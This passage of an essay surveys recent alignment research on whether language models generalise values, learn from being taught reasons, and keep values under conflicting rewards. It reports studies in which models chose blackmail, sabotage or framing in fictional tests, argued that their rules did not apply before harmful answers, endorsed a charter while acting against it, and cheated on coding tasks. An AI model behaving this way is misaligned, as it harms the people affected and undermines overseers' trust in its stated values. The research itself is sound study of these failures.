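Language models know far more about people than Armstrong's programs did, so they might be better at seeing which feature matters. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed a model a series of choices by one user, who might, for example, always pick a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. Then they separated the features, asking the model whether the same user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

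The experiment used 11 moral values, such as honesty and tradition, and 20 surface preferences that people had judged to be shallow. The choices came from eight areas of life, including healthcare and finance. Across about 105,000 answers, the nine models followed the deeper value 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The table shows each model's rate and the results of two further experiments.

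| Model | Usual instructions | Asked to reason first | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

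Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Reasoning also lowered performance, apparently because the surface features kept coming up in it. The number of examples made almost no difference, which isn't surprising, since 40 choices that fit both explanations are no more informative than five.

For the same reason, a model that followed the surface preference hadn't made a logical mistake, since the user might have cared most about formality. More worryingly, the models scored only 33 per cent even when told to follow the deeper value. They did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have had trouble recognising the value. We don't know how well people would do, because those who checked the questions were told what the user valued. All nine models are also well behind today's, and they learned about the user from a prompt, not from training.

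*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports more recent experiments, in which models trained on a person's reactions in conversations with a counsellor took on the belief behind those reactions. Models that had come to believe they were worthless stated their own needs less often in unrelated tasks. So a model can sometimes learn something deeper from surface behaviour, though in this case it learned a belief about itself, not a moral value.

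It is hard to predict how training a model on one value will affect its other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how much this changed their support for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity as it acted for and against each value predicted this much better (0.45), but still left most of the variation unexplained. Training a model on a value may therefore have side effects that the value's name doesn't suggest.

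### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to shape the character of its Claude models. An earlier version listed separate principles. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This approach relies heavily on generalisation. A model that understands the reason for a rule might also work out what to do in cases the rule's writers didn't think of.

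In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report experiments at Anthropic that support this approach. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

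They then tried examples that were much less like the test. In these, a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. They worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times the size, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The generalising model would predict this if the advice taught Claude what to care about. However, another version of Claude had rewritten the advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so we can't credit the whole effect to reasons.

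A much simpler experiment shows why that matters. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box. It boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 per cent. But it also rose, to 62.5 per cent, when the added sentence was instead an irrelevant one saying that the question was part of a larger set, and de la Fuente and Conmy don't know why.

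Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. They trained three versions of a model on the same five rules. One version's training gave no reason for the rules, another's gave the reason that the model's constitution imposed them, and the third's gave a reason based on American interests. The three versions behaved much alike. The study used one fairly small model, and national advantage is an odd reason for being honest, so a better explanation might have helped more.

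### When later rewards disagree

Further training can undermine even well-taught values. Khursheed and colleagues next rewarded their models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The models with rules were slower to learn this than the original model, but ended up doing it nearly as often. They retained the rules, but before 92 per cent of their harmful answers they argued that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model.

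In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model read many documents about a charter for assigning trading ships fairly. They then gave it examples in which the fairest choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But if profit was chosen over the charter in just 2 per cent of the examples, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, while still endorsing it in conversation. In a related experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit. These models could extend the value in words without acting on it, which supports the objection to Armstrong's claim.

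The documents also helped only unevenly with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. One model's compliance with those rules rose from 19 to 53 per cent, and another's from 26 to 37. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that stories about well-behaved AIs improved a model's answers to questions close to the stories, but made no clear difference when it acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by combining documents about the constitution with stories, which cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. They found that such gains survived later training with rewards, but those rewards favoured harmless behaviour, so they didn't conflict with what the model had learned.

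Rewards can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements well beyond the subjects they had trained on. Bad rewards also don't necessarily erase everything a model has learned. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for cheating on coding tasks. The models that had learned the rules then cheated on those tasks too, but on written tasks they still cheated only about half as often as the original model.
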